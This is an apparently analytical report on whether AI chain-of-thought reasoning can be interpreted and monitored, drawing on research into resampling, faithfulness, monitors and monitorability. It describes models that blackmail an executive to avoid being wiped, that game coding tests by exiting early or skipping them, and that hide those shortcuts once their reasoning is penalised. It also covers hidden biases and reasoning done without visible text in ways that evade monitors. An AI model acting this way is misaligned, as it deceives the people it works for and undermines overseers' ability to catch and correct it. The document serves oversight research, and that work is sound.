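The answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the number. When C is removed, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Removing B makes no such difference, probably because the problem itself also gives the 60 metres.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions like this one. Each question showed how the sentence would begin after the removal, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was right only 40% of the time.

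The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Their ordinary sense of how arguments work seems to have helped them somewhat with DeepSeek-R1 but misled them with Qwen3.

The task was unusual in that both models solved every problem correctly, and sums this easy may hardly require a chain of thought. People might do better on a harder problem, where later steps depend on earlier results.

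Removing a single sentence also can't show that the model depends on information it has in two places. If the problem and sentence B both give the distance, the model needs one of them, but it doesn't matter which. Models are also good at working around damage to their text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), researchers inserted random characters, false facts or an unrelated topic into the reasoning of nine models, then had each model continue from its altered text. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, although some of the insertions made their texts more than three times as long.

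An overseer would rarely need to know why a model mentioned the length of a sprint at one point rather than another. The answer, that James runs 540 metres a week, is the same either way. Levy and colleagues argue that people who misjudge these small connections between sentences may draw wrong conclusions from them. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed account of how the model got from one sentence to the next, but the experiment didn't test whether people could tell what a final decision depended on.

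### Running the reasoning again

Resampling directly measures a sentence's effect on the model's decision. A researcher cuts the chain of thought just before the sentence and has the model continue from there many times, to see how often it reaches each outcome. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) typically used 100 continuations per sentence.

Some of the continuations begin with a sentence that means much the same as the original, while others take a different direction. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the outcomes with the original sentence and the outcomes when something different takes its place. Macar and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

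importance = sum over all outcomes of q × ln(q/p)

Here p is the share of runs with the sentence that reach a given outcome, and q is the share of runs without it that do. In an invented example, a model makes a threat in 60% of runs with the sentence and 30% of runs without it. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18. If the rate without the sentence were 57%, the importance would be only about 0.002.

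A model can also bring an idea back a few lines after the researchers have removed it, which makes the idea seem less important than it is. So the researchers resample whenever the idea returns. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds before it stops returning. They then calculate a second measure of the idea's importance, using only the continuations in which it never comes back.

The researchers applied these measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research. A model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail.

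Sentences about self-preservation in these texts, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. They had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, that importance would mean a change of at most a few percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, mattered more.

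Macar and colleagues don't regard this as proof that self-preservation played no part. The prompt still describes the coming wipe even when the sentence is gone, so the network could respond to that threat without writing about it. They also studied only a few prompts.

A person reading one of these chains of thought could easily find the blackmail plan and stop the email, but might then fix the wrong thing. A company that believed the sentence about survival might promise the model that nobody would delete it, and the blackmail might continue. The first measure of importance would not have helped much either, because it was roughly equal for every kind of sentence. Plans stood out from other sentences only when importance was measured by keeping an idea out permanently.

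The way researchers change a text also affects the result. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage a model from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other texts had little effect on average. When they resampled until the model itself produced a similar sentence, some of these sentences eliminated the blackmail. This is another reason for caution about Levy's test, which removes part of the text and so leaves a version the model might never have produced.

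### Hints that act a little at a time

Resampling can also show how a hint works when the chain of thought never mentions it. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its opening sentences into a new prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times.

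The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often in texts with a hint.

A reader who searches a biased chain of thought for a lie would probably not find one. Every sentence may seem sensible, and the bias is in which sentences the model included.

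In a more realistic test, Macar and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name and email address. The chains of thought in such tests almost never mention race or gender, but the names changed how often the model made certain ordinary remarks, such as that the candidate was overqualified. On average, these remarks accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between candidates with typically Black female and White male names, although the link was statistically clear for only five of the eight résumés. Someone reading a single rejection would see a plausible comment about seniority, because the pattern appears only when researchers compare hundreds of texts.

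### The cost of resampling

Suppose a chain of thought has 150 sentences. With 100 continuations for each sentence, a full analysis takes 15,000 continuations. The average continuation is about half as long as the original chain of thought, so the model writes roughly 7,500 times as much text as the original.

If the original text had 3,000 tokens, which is within the usual range for Young's models, the analysis would use about 22 million tokens. At an invented price of $2 per million, it would cost $45, before any repeated rounds to measure resilience. Having a person read the text for ten minutes would cost about $17 at the earlier wage of $100 an hour. Spending $45 on one serious incident is trivial, but running the analysis on every answer from a service that handles 10,000 questions a day would cost $450,000 a day.

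Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the amount of computing it needs, and they consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. They suggest focusing on the most promising places in the text, which a person who has read it could help choose. If only five sentences seem to bear on the decision, testing them would take 500 continuations.

Their résumé study saved computation in another way. They generated 500 texts for each version of a résumé, continued each text only once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. The results reveal a good deal about how the model handles that prompt, but little about any one text. A company that screens every applicant with the same instructions could do such a study once and apply the results to all of them.

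### Predicting a model from its explanations

The evidence so far casts doubt on models' explanations of their own behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these explanations are still useful. Its criterion is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, which is close to this report's test of interpretability.

In a typical case, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. An observer then has to predict the model's decision on a second patient, whose record differs in one or two details. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

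score = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, it scores 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations corrected up to about a third of the observers' mistakes. The main test used explanations written for users, but chains of thought led to the same conclusion.

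Most of this benefit didn't depend on the model explaining its own answer. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop was consistent across all five families of models, which suggests that a model's own explanation does contain something that another model can't supply.

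Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. One question asked whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, and most on diabetes, with 43%.

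The observers were language models, so the study doesn't establish how well people would do. Randomness also limits how much any explanation can help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on a single run, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. For one model, Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues calculated that even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would score 78%. The actual score was 36%, so randomness accounted for only part of the shortfall.

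These results are compatible with those of Levy and colleagues. By reading an explanation, an observer can learn that a model gives weight to a patient's age without knowing which sentence led to which. For oversight, being able to predict the model's answer for the next patient is usually more valuable than knowing how the sentences are connected. Each correct prediction also means one fewer case to run, though a reviewer would still want to test some cases to catch explanations like GPT-5.2's.

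### When a model needs to write things down

METR suggests judging which facts a chain of thought is likely to contain by thinking of it as a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint, such as "the answer is C", without writing anything about it. But if using the hint takes several steps, the model has to write some of them down, where people can read them.

METR gave models maths problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. A clue might say that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. Suppose a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The story about the dream is false, so the text fails a strict test of faithfulness. But the text contains the whole calculation, so a reader would know that 23 did not come from solving the original problem.

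METR therefore also used a looser standard, which a chain of thought could meet either by showing every major step or by acknowledging the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that may have failed this standard. Models often failed the strict standard, even on difficult clues. An automated monitor could usually detect when a model had used a clue, even from an unfaithful chain of thought.

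The experiment was artificial. METR had to tell the models firmly to use the clues, because otherwise they often ignored them, and the instruction may also have made them more likely to write about the clues. Using a clue is also a weak substitute for the behaviour that worries overseers, such as hiding a flaw in a program.

Still, the distinction fits the other evidence. The blackmail plans took several steps and appeared in the text, while the bias about job candidates required no steps and didn't appear. METR expects the same division elsewhere. A reader has a good chance of finding a complicated scheme, but should use experiments to look for flattery or discrimination. The boundary will also move as models improve, because a more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it down.

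Overseers can make bad behaviour more complicated, so that a model is more likely to need written reasoning to carry it out. METR suggests, for example, questioning two copies of a model separately. A single copy might lie without any written reasoning, but two copies would have to settle on the same lie, which is harder to do without working it out in writing.

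## Using one model to read another's chain of thought

Few companies could afford to have people read every chain of thought their AI systems produce. A second model, the monitor, can read them all and flag anything suspicious, so that people read only what it flags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as typical practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitoring saves human time more clearly than any other use of readable output, but it uses computing power and depends on the text continuing to reveal what matters.

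### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI has a monitor check the coding agents its staff use. When the company described this system in March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most capable models. It read the agents' chains of thought as well as their actions.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, the system had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour, such as coherent scheming.

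If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people had to read at most one session in 20,000. If an ordinary session takes five minutes to read and an alert takes half an hour to investigate (both figures are invented), reading all 20 million sessions at $100 an hour would cost about $167 million and occupy about 2,000 people for the five months. Investigating 1,000 alerts at the same rate would cost $50,000.

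But no company would have hired 2,000 people to do this. A more realistic alternative is a monitor that reads only the agents' actions, and nobody has reported how many of the 1,000 cases it would have caught. The figures therefore show how much reading OpenAI avoided by using a monitor, but not how much of that reduction depended on the monitor having access to the chains of thought.

The computing cost is also unknown, and it could easily exceed the cost of the human readers. If an average session has 50,000 tokens and the monitor costs $2 per million tokens, checking 20 million sessions costs $2 million, or 40 times as much as investigating the alerts.

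The biggest unknown is how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported through other channels, along with others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. A perfect record on a small number of reports also proves little. If there were 20 reports, a monitor that misses 10% of such cases would have a 12% chance of flagging them all.

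Spot checks would not help much either. If one unflagged session in 20,000 contained a serious problem, someone who read 1,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding nothing. As with human reviewers, planted cases like those OpenAI's staff created would give a better estimate of the miss rate.

The monitor also checked sessions after the agents had acted, so an alert could limit the damage or prevent a repeat but could not stop the first mistake. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system could eventually check actions before agents take them.

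### What the written reasoning adds

An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), did compare monitors with and without access to the model's reasoning. The researchers studied one of the company's most advanced models while it was learning to write code. The model earned a reward if its code passed a set of tests, and it sometimes passed them with a shortcut instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

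In one published example, the model writes in its chain of thought that a real solution would be hard and that the tests check only one function. It then considers how to "fudge" the result and makes a function always return "true". Someone who saw only the code might think that line was an honest placeholder, but the chain of thought makes the intention clear.

Two shortcuts spread to nearly every task. In one, the program exited before all the tests had run, and in the other, it raised an error that made the system skip the tests. Once the researchers knew about these shortcuts, they could find them with a simple text search and use the results to score two monitors. Both monitors used GPT-4o with instructions to look for cheating. One read everything, including the chain of thought, while the other read only the actions and final outputs. The table shows the share of shortcuts each one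 caught.

| Shortcut | Actions and outputs only | With the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Exiting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor with the chain of thought was slightly less precise. Of the sessions it flagged, 77% contained one of the two shortcuts, compared with 81% for the other monitor. Some of the remaining flags may have been correct, since both monitors were looking for any kind of cheating.

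At these rates, the monitor would miss roughly 400 of 1,000 shortcuts without the reasoning and 50 with it. With the reasoning, it would also flag about 1,230 sessions for people to read, instead of 740. If we assume each session takes ten minutes to read, the extra reading would cost about $8,200, or $23 for each additional shortcut caught.

The monitor was weaker than the model it monitored, and the even weaker GPT-4o-mini also caught some of the cheating. A company may therefore be able to monitor an expensive model with a cheaper one.

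The two shortcuts were so common that people would have found them without a monitor. Baker and colleagues say their team noticed the first at the same time as the monitor and would probably have found the second soon afterwards. A monitor is more useful for a shortcut that works on only one problem, because a person who reads a few samples is unlikely to find it. The monitor found several of these, but without an answer key the researchers couldn't calculate how many it missed.

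### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can detect a property of a model's behaviour from the evidence it sees. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain why OpenAI measures this rather than faithfulness. If a model doing long multiplication doesn't write that 2 × 2 = 4, its chain of thought is an incomplete record of the calculation, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. And a complete record doesn't help a monitor that can't understand it.

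OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the company's main study of the subject, a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the model |
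| Process | Set a problem that has only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took, such as using a particular theorem |
| Outcome property | Set a task where they can reliably check the output for a property, such as cheating | Whether the output has that property |

Outcome tests come closest to what an overseer needs, because they can measure whether the monitor catches misbehaviour. A monitor that is good at spotting theorems could still miss fraud.

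The score multiplies the true-positive rate, which is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, by the true-negative rate, which is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score and calls these rates sensitivity and specificity. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

The score is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to what a monitor would cost to use. The following table gives the scores of four invented monitors. The last column shows how many false alarms each would raise in 20 million sessions, where nearly all the sessions are innocent.

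| Monitor | Real cases flagged | Innocent cases left alone | Score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 20 million |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 10 million |
| Good | 90% | 99% | 0.891 | 200,000 |
| Good, with few false alarms | 90% | 99.99% | 0.900 | 2,000 |

The last two monitors have almost the same score, but at half an hour per alert, investigating the false alarms would cost $10 million for one and $100,000 for the other. OpenAI's internal monitor raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts in total, so it can't have raised false alarms on more than about one session in 20,000. A benchmark with a few hundred innocent examples could not measure a rate that low.

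Intervention tests have a further difficulty, because nobody can tell which individual answers the change caused. If a model gives a particular answer in 60% of runs with a hint and 30% without it, the hint must account for at least half of those answers:

share caused by the hint ≥ (60% − 30%) ÷ 60% = 50%

The monitor therefore gets full marks for true positives if it flags at least half of them.

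Chance can distort this calculation. OpenAI runs each prompt 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Even if the change has no effect, the measured result will be higher in the first group about half the time, and the monitor's score then drops because it failed to detect an influence that doesn't exist. To reduce this problem, Guan and colleagues use 60% of the runs to decide whether the change had a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score.

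In one OpenAI test of whether models deliberately underperform, monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. After the correction, fewer than 10% of the questions still showed a clear effect, too few to support any conclusion. The model had mostly stopped underperforming, so the monitor had little left to detect.

### Paying for text that is easier to monitor

In almost every setting the researchers tested, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low in a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user.

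Giving the monitor more computing power also improved its predictions, and they improved faster when it could read the chain of thought. A company therefore gets more from a larger monitoring budget if the monitored model writes readable reasoning.

Models that wrote longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, so developers can choose between a large model that writes a little and a smaller one that writes a lot. OpenAI found that the smaller model could be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it needed more computing. The researchers call this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

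Whether the extra computing cost is worth paying depends on how expensive an uncaught fault would be. Suppose a company uses a large model that costs two cents per answer and could switch to a smaller one that costs three. One answer in 10,000 contains a fault that would cost $5,000 if nobody caught it, and switching would raise the monitor's catch rate from 80% to 90%. The company would then avoid an average loss of five cents per answer for an extra cent of computing. If the typical fault cost $500, it would avoid a loss of only half a cent per answer and should keep the large model.

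This calculation leaves out the loss in ability and the longer wait for each answer. The evidence for the trade-off also has gaps. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was noticeably off the trend. It also measured ability only in maths, science and coding.

A cheaper option is to question the model afterwards. The researchers asked models questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This generally improved monitorability, especially for models that had written little the first time. Monitorability improved less when the monitor read only the model's reply. A company could ask follow-up questions only in cases that already look doubtful, to avoid paying for extra text on every answer. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

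### Penalties on written reasoning

A developer with a good monitor may also want to use it in training, penalising the model whenever its chain of thought mentions a shortcut. Baker and colleagues tried this on simple coding tasks where software could detect the cheating independently. With a little of this training, the model became more capable without cheating more often. With further training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer showed it. Approval training had a similar effect on answers, because it rewarded whatever the judge liked to read.

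Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar pattern in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, the reward also depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the chain of thought, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

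If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise reflects a rise in actual shortcuts, 888 would have appeared in the text at first and 112 would not. By the end there would be 1,260 shortcuts, with about 800 appearing in the text and 460 missing from it. A team that relied on the chains of thought would see a slight decline in shortcuts even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change. A developer can avoid this effect by keeping the reasoning out of the reward, but doing so gives up a training signal that might improve the model in the short run.

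Even then, the reasoning may become hard to monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with faulty rewards that depended only on the output. On one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. On another, the model scored two answers that people liked equally and was rewarded for scoring the one from Google's Gemini higher. The third task rewarded code that passed some of its tests but failed others.

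The models learned to do what the rewards favoured, and did so in 87% of cases on average, while their chains of thought mostly still discussed the stated task. In the word-limit task, a model might plan a short answer in its chain of thought and then write one three times too long. A monitor that read the chains of thought flagged only 18% of the cases. The average monitorability score was 0.13, lower than a coin flip would get.

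This result looks very different from the 95% that Baker and colleagues reported, but their monitor read the model's actions as well as its reasoning, while Yan and Hewitt's monitor didn't see the output. A program that counts words would catch every answer over the limit and cost almost nothing to run, and comparing a few hundred scores would reveal the preference for Gemini. The coding task is harder to check, because a team with incomplete tests doesn't know which ones are missing. Habits like these also take little planning, so the models had less need to write about them.

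Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy. They gave a language model samples of outputs with high and low rewards, asked it to work out what the reward favoured, and put its description into the prompt during training. The models began to discuss the faulty reward openly, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the version of the score. The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

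### Influences the reasoning leaves out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. To diagnose a patient, for instance, it might have to convert laboratory values into other units in writing, but could then take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. The rule suggested by the earlier evidence, that monitors work best when a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, is therefore too simple.

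The researchers used difficult tasks with many possible answers. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without it. This rules out the possibility that the chain of thought only justified an answer the model had already reached.

They then compared the model's answers with and without a given detail, using the same calculation as in the intervention tests. If a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, that detail must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. A monitorable chain of thought should mention this influence in at least a fifth of those answers.

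On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence. The influence of sex may have been medically reasonable, since doctors also consider it, but a monitor would have been just as unlikely to notice an unreasonable influence.

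The four models came from the openly available Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and the tasks involved no misbehaviour. Like METR, Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when the behaviour itself takes many consecutive reasoning steps. But their results suggest a monitor can miss a bias even in a long and necessary chain of thought.

Finding such a bias takes experiments, which require much more computing than monitoring. The smallest effect the researchers counted was about eight percentage points. When the model's success rate is near 50%, distinguishing an effect of that size from chance takes roughly 300 runs with the detail and 300 without it. At 3,000 tokens per run and $2 per million tokens, testing one detail for one patient would cost $3.60. A monitor at the same price would cost 0.6 cents to read a single chain of thought.

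Testing one detail for every patient at a hospital that sees 10,000 a day would cost $36,000 a day. The hospital could instead test 300 typical patients for $1,080 and repeat the test whenever it changed the model. As in the résumé study, the results would reveal a general bias but not whether it affected a particular person.

### Reasoning without visible text

A monitor can't read reasoning that the model never writes down. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

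AISI has since measured how much some models can do without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

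These times are estimates of how hard the problems are. The results are for maths, and planning a fraud in someone's accounts may need different abilities. The test also measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and a model with this ability may still write its reasoning out in ordinary use. But the results weaken the assumption that a model has to put any demanding plan into words.

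AISI also found that newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning includes when instructed to, although they have trouble keeping this up over very long texts. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring.

OpenAI expects the decline to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that the better initial training makes a model at predicting text, the better it reasons without visible text. Some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability, based on two training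 runs. That study tested monitors directly, whereas the 2026 study measured abilities that could make monitoring harder, which its researchers describe as imperfect substitutes for monitorability itself.

A model can be harder to monitor without causing more harm. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer as they get harder to monitor. For example, if an older model caused 100 serious faults in a million sessions and the monitor missed 5% of them, five would get through. If a newer model caused ten and the monitor missed 40%, four would get through, so the newer model's expected loss would be slightly lower.

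But the company would find this harder to confirm for the newer model. Ten real faults in a million sessions would be too few to tell a monitor that misses 40% of them from one that misses 20%.
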